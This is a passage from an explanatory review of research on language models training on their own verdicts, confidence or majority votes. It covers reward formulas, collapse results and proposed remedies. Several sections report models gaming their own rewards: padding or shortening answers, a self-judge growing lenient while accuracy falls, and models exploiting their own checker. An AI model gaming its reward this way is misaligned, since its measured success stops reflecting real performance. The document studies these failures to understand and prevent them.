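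The check will probably get worse after the first round, because that round removes the errors the model can recognise and trains it on those it can't. In the extreme case, where the model always gives the same verdict on the same answer, every kept answer passes again and accuracy stays at 64%. *Mind the Gap* reports a similar effect in its knockout tournaments, where each round generally added less because the surviving wrong answers were increasingly ones that fooled the judge.

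When the team repeated the whole cycle with Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models of different sizes. With the word-probability method, the gap disappeared after one round. Some of the first-round improvement in accuracy came from the 7B and 14B models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from judgement.

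Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, probably because the model rejected rare correct answers and stopped producing them. Combining different kinds of checks helped somewhat, because their results agreed only weakly and an answer that passed several was more likely to be correct.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each puzzle describes people who each either always tell the truth or always lie, and the solver must work out which are which. The researchers had the model judge each of its solutions several times, discarded the doubtful cases, and trained it towards the solutions it accepted and away from those it rejected.

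Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, started at 31.0% and reached 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% after successive rounds of self-checking. The last increase is doubtful because the team tried four acceptance thresholds in the third round, and the other three ended below 43.3%. A single round with the answer key instead of self-checking reached 46.6%. Using the key for one round after two self-checked rounds gave 52.6%, so the model could still learn a good deal that it wasn't learning from its own verdicts. In a separate measurement, one round of self-checking raised pass@1 but left pass@32 almost unchanged, as expected from sharpening.

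The larger Gemma 3 12B did much better when it revised its solutions and trained on pairs in which it had changed a rejected solution into an accepted one, rising from 47.5% to 52.8%. A round with the answer key reached 53.6%. This comparison somewhat overstates the success of self-checking, because further rounds with the key can add to the gain. A second round, on larger puzzles, took the 4B model from 46.6% to 53.3%. Still, the 12B result shows that a model with good enough judgement can get most of the benefit of one round of outside checking without the key.

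Continuing to train a model after the gains have stopped can make it worse. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds of R-Zero, a system in which one copy of a model writes questions and another learns from majority votes on the answers. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9.

Wang and colleagues trained a small model on each round's text and measured how much harder the next round's text was to predict. This measure of novelty reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. With a perfect fit, it equals

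$$\mathrm{KL}(D_t\,\|\,D_{t-1})+H(D_t)-H(D_{t-1}),$$

where the first term measures how far the text of round $t$ has moved from that of the previous round and $H$ measures variety. A value of zero can therefore mean that nothing changed, or that the text did change while losing an equal amount of variety. Nor does the measure detect errors, since a new mistake counts as novelty. It may still be useful for deciding when to stop, since Wang and colleagues report the same pattern for five other methods.

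### A mathematical model of the slowdown

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the levelling-off with a pair of equations. It measures ability by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability of a response, so lower values count as better. Solver uncertainty $U_s$ is the uncertainty of one random response. Verifier uncertainty $U_v$ is the uncertainty of a response chosen from several. To choose it, the model scores the candidates, drops those below a threshold and keeps the one with the least uncertainty for its length.

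Sun and colleagues assume that the difference $G=U_s-U_v$ drives improvement in both:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha E,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta E,\qquad E\approx kG-b.$$

Time $t$ counts passes through the training questions, $k$ and $b$ are constants, and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so the solver improves faster and the gap shrinks. The solution is an exponential approach to a limit,

$$U_s(t)\approx U_{s,\infty}+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0-\frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t},$$

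where $G_0$ is the initial gap. Take $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $k=0.5$ and $b=0$, with the solver starting at 10 and the verifier at 8. The gap falls from 2 to 1.21 after one pass and 0.27 after four, and both uncertainties settle at 6. If $b$ is positive, the gap never closes completely.

The exponential curve follows mathematically from the equations, but the equations are assumptions inspired by potential energy in physics. Sun and colleagues call the approach phenomenological because it describes the course of training without deriving it from how networks learn. It remains a conjecture that the gap causes the improvement.

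Taken literally, the equations also imply that a worse start leads to a better finish. If the solver in the example starts at 12 instead of 10, it ends at 4 instead of 6. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the benefit of a larger initial gap, but it is hard to believe as a general rule.

For Phi-4-mini, another small Microsoft model, exponential curves fitted ten rounds of uncertainty measurements well, with $R^2$ above 0.9 on two mathematics datasets and with two checking methods. This is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, because an exponential with adjustable constants will fit many curves that fall and flatten. Training also reduces uncertainty directly, whether or not the answers improve. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 30.3% to 45.1% for MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% for GSM8K, but the curves were fitted to uncertainty rather than accuracy.

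The model also predicts that better training answers from outside lower $U_v$, which widens the gap and restarts improvement. To a first approximation, the final result depends on the total amount of outside data, not on when it arrives.

To test this, the team replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, either at the start, evenly throughout or late in training. On MATH, this raised final accuracy above that of self-improvement alone by an average of 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, Phi gained 0.1 points and Llama lost 0.8. Both small models reached nearly 89% there without DeepSeek-V3, which scored 91.2% itself, so its answers could add little. Timing changed accuracy by about one point or less in three of the four cases. For Llama on MATH, the difference was 2.2 points in favour of early use, so timing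 may matter more than the approximation suggests.

### What the information argument leaves open

The data-processing inequality treats anything that follows from the weights as already known, however long it would take to work out. By this standard, writing down the two prime factors of a huge number adds no information to the number itself, even though someone who has only the number may never find them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) therefore proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. On this measure, computation can create information by turning data into a form from which such an observer learns more.

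A model can improve itself by getting better at using facts it already has. For example, a model that reliably multiplies single digits may still guess wrong when asked for the product of two long numbers. It can work out the product step by step, check the steps and train on the result. It may then need less written working for similar problems, even though its weights contain no new facts about arithmetic.

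The inequality also doesn't determine where a loop stops. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, 50 samples almost always included a correct answer, but selection by probability often failed to pick it. Lucky guesses explain some of the correct answers on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, but they are less likely on GSM8K and MATH. A better self-check might pick out more of the correct answers, provided the weights contain what is needed to recognise them.

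However, computation can't replace a missing fact. A model that knows the rules of sudoku could in principle work out a puzzle's solution from the clues and check it. But it can't deduce the score of a basketball game from other things it knows, so if the training data contained no evidence of the score, self-checking won't recover it.

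## What happens when a model is trained on its own confidence or agreement?

Most of the loops described so far trained a model for a few rounds on answers selected from its own output. Reinforcement learning can run for hundreds of steps and needs only a score for each answer. In 2025 several teams took that score from the model's own confidence, or from the agreement among its samples, and reported gains close to those from an answer key. But longer runs often ended in training collapse, where accuracy falls while the reward stays high or rises.

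### Certainty rewards and agreement rewards

Before each token, meaning a word or part of a word, a language model assigns a probability to everything in its vocabulary. Certainty rewards measure how concentrated these probabilities are. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, whose reward is self-certainty:

$$r_{\mathrm{SC}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\left(U\,\|\,p_t\right).$$

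Here $y$ is an answer of $|y|$ tokens to question $x$, $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution for the $t$-th token, and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is zero if $p_t$ equals $U$ at every position and grows as the model's probabilities become more uneven.

Token entropy measures nearly the same thing from the other side. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely, so the reward is its negative:

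$$r_{\mathrm{H}}(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H(p_t),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

If a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the self-certainty is 0.43. If the model becomes more confident and assigns 0.97 to the most likely token and 0.01 to each of the others, entropy falls to 0.17 and self-certainty rises to 2.08. Neither number depends on whether the most likely token is correct. Other certainty rewards use only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, either averaging their logarithms (trajectory entropy) or multiplying the probabilities together.

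Agreement rewards compare the final answers of several samples. The simplest is the majority vote from the bakery example,

$$r_{\mathrm{MV}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{ans}(y)=\mathrm{maj}(Y)\right],$$

which is 1 if the answer matches the most common one in the group $Y$ and 0 otherwise. This is the reward in TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning. The name refers to training on the very questions the model is about to face, without their answers.

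R-Zero, which lost accuracy in its later rounds when Wang and colleagues tested it, also trains on majority votes. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes problems for another copy, the solver, to answer. According to He and colleagues, the proposer gets the highest reward when the solver's confidence is near 50%. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) adds that R-Zero keeps only problems whose solve rate falls within a fixed band.

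It makes sense to look for problems on which the solver's samples disagree, because it can learn only from those. If all samples agree, they get the same reward, and the usual update subtracts the group's average, so the model doesn't change. However, the majority answer is also most likely to be wrong when the samples disagree.

### The first results

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers to each test question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. These scores are on the same questions the model trained on, but it also improved on mathematics tests it had not trained on.

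Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with each of three rewards and compared the results on separate test questions. The last two columns cover tests of writing code and predicting a program's output.

| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
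| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, the run trained on majority votes did about as well as the run trained on an answer key, and the run trained on self-certainty did slightly worse. The self-certainty run did best on code, which none of the three had practised. These gains did not continue with longer training. If they had, answer keys for mathematics would have been almost unnecessary.

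### Why the leading answer keeps gaining

He and colleagues explain both the gains and their end with a short calculation. Let $\pi_k$ be the model at step $k$, and suppose the next model $\pi$ maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from $\pi_k$:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}.$$

Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, gives

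$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the sum come out right. With a majority-vote reward, answers that agree with the majority have $r=1$ and all others have $r=0$. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer before the step and $p^*$ its probability afterwards, then

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.72 when $\beta=1$. An answer with a 60% share has odds of 1.5. Three steps raise the odds to 4.08, 11.1 and then 30.1, which correspond to shares of 80%, 92% and 97%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so in the bakery problem this process would soon make the wrong answer, 93, nearly certain.

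Real training covers only part of the distance in each step. He and colleagues write this as

$$p_{k+1}=p_k+\eta_k\left(p^*_{k+1}-p_k\right),$$

with $\eta_k$ between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 1 concludes that $p_k$ approaches 1, and does so geometrically, if two assumptions hold. One is that the majority answer never changes. The other, as they state it in the main text, is that the majority's share rises at every step.

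The second assumption is too weak for the conclusion, because a share that goes from 60% to 65%, 67.5%, 68.75% and so on rises forever without passing 70%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption that is sufficient, namely that $\eta_k$ never falls below some fixed positive number. For example, at a share of 70% the target of the next step is 86%, so a model that always covers at least a tenth of the distance to its target can't stay near 70%.

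One inequality in the proof also points the wrong way, but this is easy to repair. Writing $\alpha=e^{1/\beta}$, the share of all other answers shrinks in each step by the factor

$$1-\eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_k}.$$

Because $p_k$ never drops below its starting value, this factor stays below a fixed number less than 1, and the probabilities of the other answers shrink to zero. The theorem's rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ applies only in the limit, and only if every step reaches its target.

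The calculation penalizes distance from the current model, which changes at each step. If the penalty instead measures distance from the original model, as in the RLVR objective given earlier, training multiplies the odds of a fixed majority answer only once, and with $\beta=1$ a 60% share would stop at 80%. This matters little in practice because the usual penalty is tiny. He and colleagues used no penalty in their default runs, and when they added one, they set $\beta=0.005$, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$. The worked figures therefore show the direction of training but not its speed.

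A direct test involved training on four single problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answer started with between 7% and 15% of the samples. After 50 steps it had between 98.5% and 99.8%, and it had never lost its lead. With eight samples, the number used in most of the paper's experiments, the most common answer is more likely to lose its lead. If two answers have true shares of 60% and 40%, the less likely one appears more often in about 17% of groups of eight.

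### What the theorem can't explain

If the theorem held for every problem in a training set, the model would end up giving its original majority answer to each problem. Its accuracy would then equal that of majority voting before training. Some actual training runs have ended far above that level, and others far below it.

After TTRL training, a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 68.1% of the time, compared with 50.8% for majority voting among 1,024 samples from the original model. He et al. describe this as a result on AIME 2024, but Zuo et al. report the 68.1% score for AMC, an easier competition. Whichever test it was, some wrong majorities must have changed into right ones, probably because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one affects its votes on others.

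Sharing weights across problems can also do damage. If a model answered 1 to every question, its samples would agree perfectly and it would get the highest possible reward. Sharpening the answers to each problem separately could never turn a reasonably good model into this one, but training the same weights on thousands of problems might. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) was among the first papers to warn that models trained on majority votes can exploit the reward.

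### The rise and the fall

The Qwen3-1.7B-Base run mentioned earlier, in which majority votes worked as well as the answer key until accuracy fell, used DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the penalty and the size of the batches between weight updates to see whether other settings would prevent the fall. With the most stable combination, accuracy still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

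The model collapsed sooner with more votes per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but it completed the full pass with eight or fewer. A larger vote is a better estimate of the model's most likely answer, but training on it also reinforces that answer more consistently. Adding the penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

The gains can come first because a wrong answer that wins the vote does limited harm while few samples give it. Suppose the most common answer to a hard problem is wrong and appears in 10% of samples, the right answer appears in 3%, and the rest are scattered among other wrong answers. Majority voting wrongly rewards the 10% and wrongly gives nothing to the 3%, but it correctly gives nothing to the other 87%. If the most common answer is right for 37% of the problems in a set and the rest look like this one, about 92%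 of all samples get the correct reward, including zero.

Despite the 92%, every positive reward on the hard problem still goes to the wrong answer. After the usual scaling by the group's average and spread, each sample with that answer gets +3.0 and every other sample, including the correct ones, gets −0.33. As the wrong answer becomes more common, the share of correct rewards on that problem shrinks towards zero.

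The five rewards that He and colleagues compared failed in three ways. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty lost accuracy slowly. The product of probabilities led to very short answers, since every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. Both entropy rewards led to repetition because they are averages, which a model can raise by padding its answer with easily predicted tokens.

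Self-certainty was also a partial exception to the collapse. It stayed steady across different numbers of samples and batch sizes, and the penalty seemed to prevent its collapse, but it also improved the model less. He and colleagues claim that collapse is inevitable, but their results show only that performance eventually got worse in nearly all the settings they tried.

Training a model on its own confidence corrected few answers in an experiment on single problems. He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding low trajectory entropy. Its greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start.

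### Confidence as a reward for code

Voting is harder to apply to programs than to numerical answers, because two correct programs for the same task can look entirely different. Jin, Zhao and colleagues therefore tested only rewards based on the model's certainty in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026). They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 6,753 programming problems and compared four such rewards with a reward based on running the programs on test cases.

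When test cases provided the reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench reached 15.4% at step 100. With token entropy as the reward, accuracy was higher for a while, peaking at 16.6% at step 30, but then declined. With self-certainty, it fell to 9.3% by step 200. Over the first 100 steps, the average answer shrank from about 7,300 tokens to about 5,300 with test cases and to between 731 and 1,049 with the certainty rewards, which left models that had largely stopped reasoning before they answered.

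The shorter answers may also explain part of the early gain. Answers were limited to 8,192 tokens, so with an average of 7,300, many were probably cut off. A model that wrote less would finish more often, even if it reasoned no better. Consistent with this, when the limit was doubled, training on certainty rewards did worse at step 80 than training on test cases.

Confidence also became a less useful signal after training on self-certainty. The model was more confident in correct and incorrect programs alike, and the gap in confidence between them was smaller than in the model trained with test cases. Once that gap closes, the reward hardly distinguishes better programs from worse ones.

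Jin and colleagues also switched from training on self-certainty to training with test cases partway through, then continued for 40 steps. The model switched after 50 steps reached 15.1%, about as good as training with tests from the beginning. The model switched after 105 steps reached only 12.0%. The 40 steps with tests were enough to undo any harm from the shorter period of self-certainty training, but not from the longer one.

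The same small model had done much better in mathematics. When He and colleagues trained it on majority votes, over 80% of its rewards stayed correct throughout the run, while almost all of the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were wrong by step 200. The two studies differ in both subject and reward, so we can't tell from them which one explains the different outcomes. Their results for self-certainty also differ, since it was one of the slowest rewards to decline in mathematics but the worst on code.

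### Small sets of problems

Whether the model collapsed depended on the size of the training set. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with up to 512 problems using three random seeds. The smaller sets did not mean less training, since the model saw each problem in the 32-problem set 600 times.

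Their explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes, whereas a large set forces it to change its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from the original, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32. That difference seems modest given how different the outcomes were.

Another possible reason is that the training stops on its own. With 32 problems, the samples soon agreed on nearly every answer, and majority voting produces no update when all the samples in a group agree. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the samples still disagree. Training on certainty rewards doesn't stop this way, because the scores of different samples never become exactly equal and the scaling enlarges whatever small differences remain.

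This would fit what Jin and colleagues found when they trained directly on the 279 test problems of LiveCodeBench. The collapse still mostly happened, but later than on the large set, at around step 70. Training on self-certainty ended at about 10%, down from 16%, while training on token entropy held at about 14%. But the number of problems could be the whole explanation, since 279 lies between the 128 that were safe in mathematics and the 512 that were not.

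Test-time training with majority votes is usually safe because it involves few problems. When He and colleagues trained a model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then levelled off, both on those problems and on AIME 2024. An agreement reward is probably best used when somebody has a small batch of questions in one field, no answers, and no need to continue training afterwards.

They then tried to make the method fail by training on 32 problems for which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers matched the answer key, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. In a related test, training on single problems whose top-scoring answers were mostly wrong corrected the model's answers to two other problems. Those two had already proved easy to correct, so the result shows only that such transfer can happen.

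### Collapse as a test of the starting model

Some models can be trained for much longer than others before they collapse. He et al. use this difference to choose models for ordinary RLVR. They train each candidate on majority votes and record the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. They call this the Model Collapse Step, but the term refers to training collapse rather than the usual meaning of "model collapse", which is a loss of variety over generations of models.

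The step ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models, and the models that lasted longer also gained more from training with an answer key. The step predicted those gains better than pass@k did. Measuring it for all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs. The method is interesting, but seven models from three families are too few to establish it.

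He and colleagues say that the method needs no answer key, but they define a reward as correct if it matches the one based on the key. Finding the step therefore requires answers to the training problems, though the method does save computation.

Larger size did not protect models from collapse. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer before collapsing than the 4-billion-parameter version, and a 3-billion-parameter model based on Llama lasted about 40 steps longer than the 8-billion-parameter version. Zuo and colleagues had argued that larger models benefit more from majority votes because their votes are more accurate. Both can be true, since a larger model may gain more at first and still collapse sooner.

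### Why early gains can mislead

A model can improve by practising 32 wrong answers, which suggests that some of the improvement has little to do with the answers. Part of it probably comes from learning the format. Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with self-certainty, and its GSM8K score rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. A model that knows no school arithmetic can't learn it from its own confidence. Before training, the model tended to produce repetitive text, and training mostly taught it to write solutions in a form that the test could score.

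Other starting scores also look too low. In tests by Zuo and colleagues, the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 46.7% on MATH-500, below the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B at 60.5%. When a baseline is that low, almost any training that tidies up the output will produce a large gain.

In He and colleagues' summary, *No Free Lunch* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the early gains to learning the right output format and the later decline to suppressing uncertain transitional words that help the model reason. He and colleagues object that base models start with more uncertainty than fine-tuned ones but collapse sooner, so uncertainty alone can't determine the outcome.

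Shao and colleagues (2025) found that some Qwen models got better at mathematics even when trained with random rewards. A random reward contains no information about which answer is correct, so any improvement must come from abilities or habits the model already has, which the training procedure somehow brings out. A gain from a confidence reward on the same models is therefore weak evidence that rewarding confidence helps, unless it is clearly larger than the gain from a random reward.

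This doesn't explain all the early results. TTRL also raised Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a Qwen model, from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. It raised DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning and presumably knew the format, from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024. That is about five more problems out of 30, on questions the model had practised. But Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to 0% on the same test. Training on majority votes does seem to help models that are often right to begin with, but the largest reported gains are poor estimates of how much it helps.

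### Can better rewards prevent the collapse?

Many researchers accept that plain majority voting is fragile and try to improve it. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against reducing dozens of samples to a single answer and discarding the rest. In the bakery problem, a majority vote ignores the three samples out of eight that gave 72. Keeping that information could slow the growth of a wrong majority, but it doesn't show which of the two answers is right.

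*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise using negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. It also describes several earlier stabilisers, including RESTRAIN, which gives partial weight to different answers and penalises low-confidence responses, and SPINE, which changes the model only at tokens where it was undecided. All of these methods should help when the vote is close, but they offer less protection against mistakes the model makes consistently. He and colleagues showed that such mistakes exist by selecting 32 problems where a wrong answer received more than 40% of the votes.

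*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the votes with a tool, so that a wrong answer can lose even when it is popular. This is a stronger remedy because part of the evidence comes from outside the model. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no formal account of when self-generated labels are reliable. Without one, it is hard to know in advance which problems need the tool.

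A different reply came in May 2026, when Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, proposed to look at the weights instead of the probabilities. For each answer they calculate the gradient, which describes how the weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. A small gradient suggests that the answer already fits the model well. The score is

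$$S(x,y)=-\sqrt{T}\,\left\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y)\right\|_2,$$

where $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token and $T$ is the number of tokens. Longer answers have smaller gradients regardless of quality, and the factor $\sqrt{T}$ corrects for this. The method, called VIGOR, then ranks the eight answers to each question and spaces their rewards evenly from −1 to +1.

Answers that VIGOR ranks higher are more likely to be correct. At step 10 of a run with Qwen2.5-3B, 70.5% of the top-ranked answers were right, compared with 52.7% of the bottom-ranked ones. After training on mathematics with VIGOR, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 69.8% on three mathematics tests, compared with 66.5% after training with Intuitor and 67.1% after training with the answer key. Accuracy declined late in training with Intuitor but not with VIGOR.

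These runs are too short to show that VIGOR avoids the collapse. The longest run Wen and colleagues report has 198 steps, while plain majority voting lasted about 1,000 steps in He and colleagues' most stable setting. The gap between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked answers had already halved by step 20, from 17.8 points to 8.9. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the model's overall improvement, but the gap would also shrink if the reward were becoming less connected with correctness. Without the length correction, the 3B model's answers kept getting longer and its GSM8K score fell to 0.08%, although the 7B model's mathematics average dropped by only about 1.5 points.

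Before training, the 7B model scored 43.1% on GSM8K, while the smaller 3B model scored 67.9%, so better formatting may again explain much of the 7B model's gain. Both models belong to the Qwen family, and Wen and colleagues did not compare VIGOR with a random reward. A convincing test would run for well over 1,000 steps on thousands of problems, with models from several families and a random reward as a control.

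A model's confidence can be a useful reward when it is confidence in an answer known to be right. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, have the model write out its reasoning and then reward it according to the log-probability it gives to a reference answer. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, this worked at least as well as the usual right-or-wrong reward. The score still depends on the model's weights, but training can't raise it by making the model surer of a different answer. The reasoning got shorter at first, as it had with the certainty rewards for code. It later recovered its length on the mathematics problems but stayed very short on long proofs and open-ended answers.

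## Can a model be trained to judge its own work?

Confidence and agreement are by-products of answering, and nobody trains a model to make them reflect whether the answer is right. But developers can train a model to read a finished answer and judge whether it is right, just as they would train any other output. A good enough judge would supply rewards for essays, proofs and complicated instructions, where answers can't be tallied for a majority vote and no simple program can check the result. If the model being trained did the judging, the loop wouldn't need a second model.

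Yuan and colleagues popularized the idea with *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Their model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, wrote several replies to each prompt and marked them out of five against written criteria. Training then made it more likely to write the best-marked reply and less likely to write the worst, and the updated model wrote and marked the replies in the next round. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model compares replies, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The process did rely on outside judgment at the start, because the model had learned to mark from a small set of replies that people had ranked.

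The replies also more than doubled in length over those rounds, and model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the win rate probably overstates the improvement. A successor, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), attributes the method's rapid levelling-off to each round training the model's replies and neglecting its judging. Model judges are also known to prefer their own writing. Here the judge wrote every candidate, so that preference can only favour whichever reply is most typical of the model, and training then makes the model more likely to write that way.

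### Shared weights, shared mistakes

A judge that makes the same errors as the writer is much worse than one that makes random errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right, 30 contain careless slips and 30 rest on a misunderstanding, such as subtracting a number of trays from a number of rolls. As a judge, it passes 80% of the right answers and only 20% of the slips, but it passes 90% of the misunderstandings because it shares them. Overall, it passes 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 80% of the right ones, which looks good enough to keep improving the model.

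In this example, the judge never changes. If training copies the accepted answers exactly, accuracy rises from 40% to 49% and then 50%, before falling to 48% and then 45%. The share of answers that pass still climbs from 65% to 85%. The slips disappear quickly, and after that the model produces either the correct answer or a mistake that it slightly favors. Asking for the verdict eight times wouldn't help much, because repeated votes average out random noise but don't correct the misunderstanding.

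Training can also change the judge. If $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ and $r_\theta(y)$ is the score that the same weights $\theta$ give it, the average reward has two sources of growth:

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r_\theta(y)=\sum_y r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)+\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y).$$

The first term on the right moves probability onto answers that already score well. The second raises the scores of answers the model already writes, and it would be zero if the judge were separate. The usual update rule treats scores as fixed and computes only the first term. But the model writes and judges with the same weights, so the update also changes the judge, and nothing in the reward penalizes the judge for becoming more lenient.

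Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) call this gradient coupling in *Soft-SVeRL* and show how much damage it can do. They trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit and a forbidden word. DeepSeek-R1 turned each instruction into a checklist beforehand. The model then judged its own replies item by item, and the reward was the share of items it marked as satisfied. On IFEval, a test whose requirements a program can check, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. The measured reward rose, as expected when a judge marks nearly every item as satisfied.

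Freezing the judge stops the drift but doesn't improve its judgments. When a frozen copy of the starting model, Command R7B, marked the checklists, the trained model scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost exactly its starting score. With GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger model from OpenAI, as the judge, the same training raised the score to 82.4%. Command R7B's verdicts were apparently of little use for training it, even before training could corrupt them.

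The remedy combines three objectives:

$$\mathcal J=\mathcal J_{\mathrm{gen}}+\lambda_v\,\mathcal J_{\mathrm{ver}}-\lambda_p\,\mathcal J_{\mathrm{part}}.$$

$\mathcal J_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the usual reward for good replies. $\mathcal J_{\mathrm{ver}}$ trains the model as a judge, partly on examples with known correct verdicts and partly on its own recent replies. For its own replies, training uses only the checklist items on which the model's repeated votes mostly agree. $\mathcal J_{\mathrm{part}}$ penalises yes votes on individual items when the reply failed the checklist as a whole. The weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ matter because too strong a penalty also suppresses deserved approvals.

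With the known verdicts and a mild penalty, the IFEval score reached 75.6%. Adding the model's own recent replies gave 76.3%, and raising the number of votes per item from three to eight gave 77.0%. These results are a real improvement over collapse, but the runs lasted only 100 steps, whereas Dash and colleagues measured collapse over 400. The training also relied on substantial outside input, in the form of labelled verdicts and checklists from a stronger model. The reported comparisons don't separate the benefit of the self-given reward from that of practising on labelled verdicts, which could account for some of the three-point gain.

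The checklist is probably the easier idea to apply elsewhere. GPT-OSS-20B accepted only 48% of the replies that met every requirement when it judged each reply as a whole, but it accepted 87% of the satisfied requirements when it judged them one at a time. Part of the difference arises because a model judging the whole reply may object to its content, which the checking program ignores. Averaging over $K$ checklist items also reduces the variance of the score to at most $1/(4K)$, but only if the errors are independent. A judge with a weakness that affects several items will tend to make the same error on each of them.

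### When checking is a short calculation

A model can judge its own work more easily on tasks where an answer is easier to check than to find. In a Countdown puzzle with the numbers 4, 6 and 7 and the target 34, finding 4 × 7 + 6 may take several tries, but checking it takes only one multiplication and one addition. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 such puzzles, using the model's own verdict on each solution as the reward, and tested them on 1,000 others.

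Reward accuracy, the share of verdicts that matched a program's, dropped around step 200. He et al. interpret the drop as the model starting to exploit its own judge. Accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, and the true solve rate rose throughout. Both models ended well above versions trained to minimise their own entropy. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B did better still, starting above 60% and finishing above 80%.

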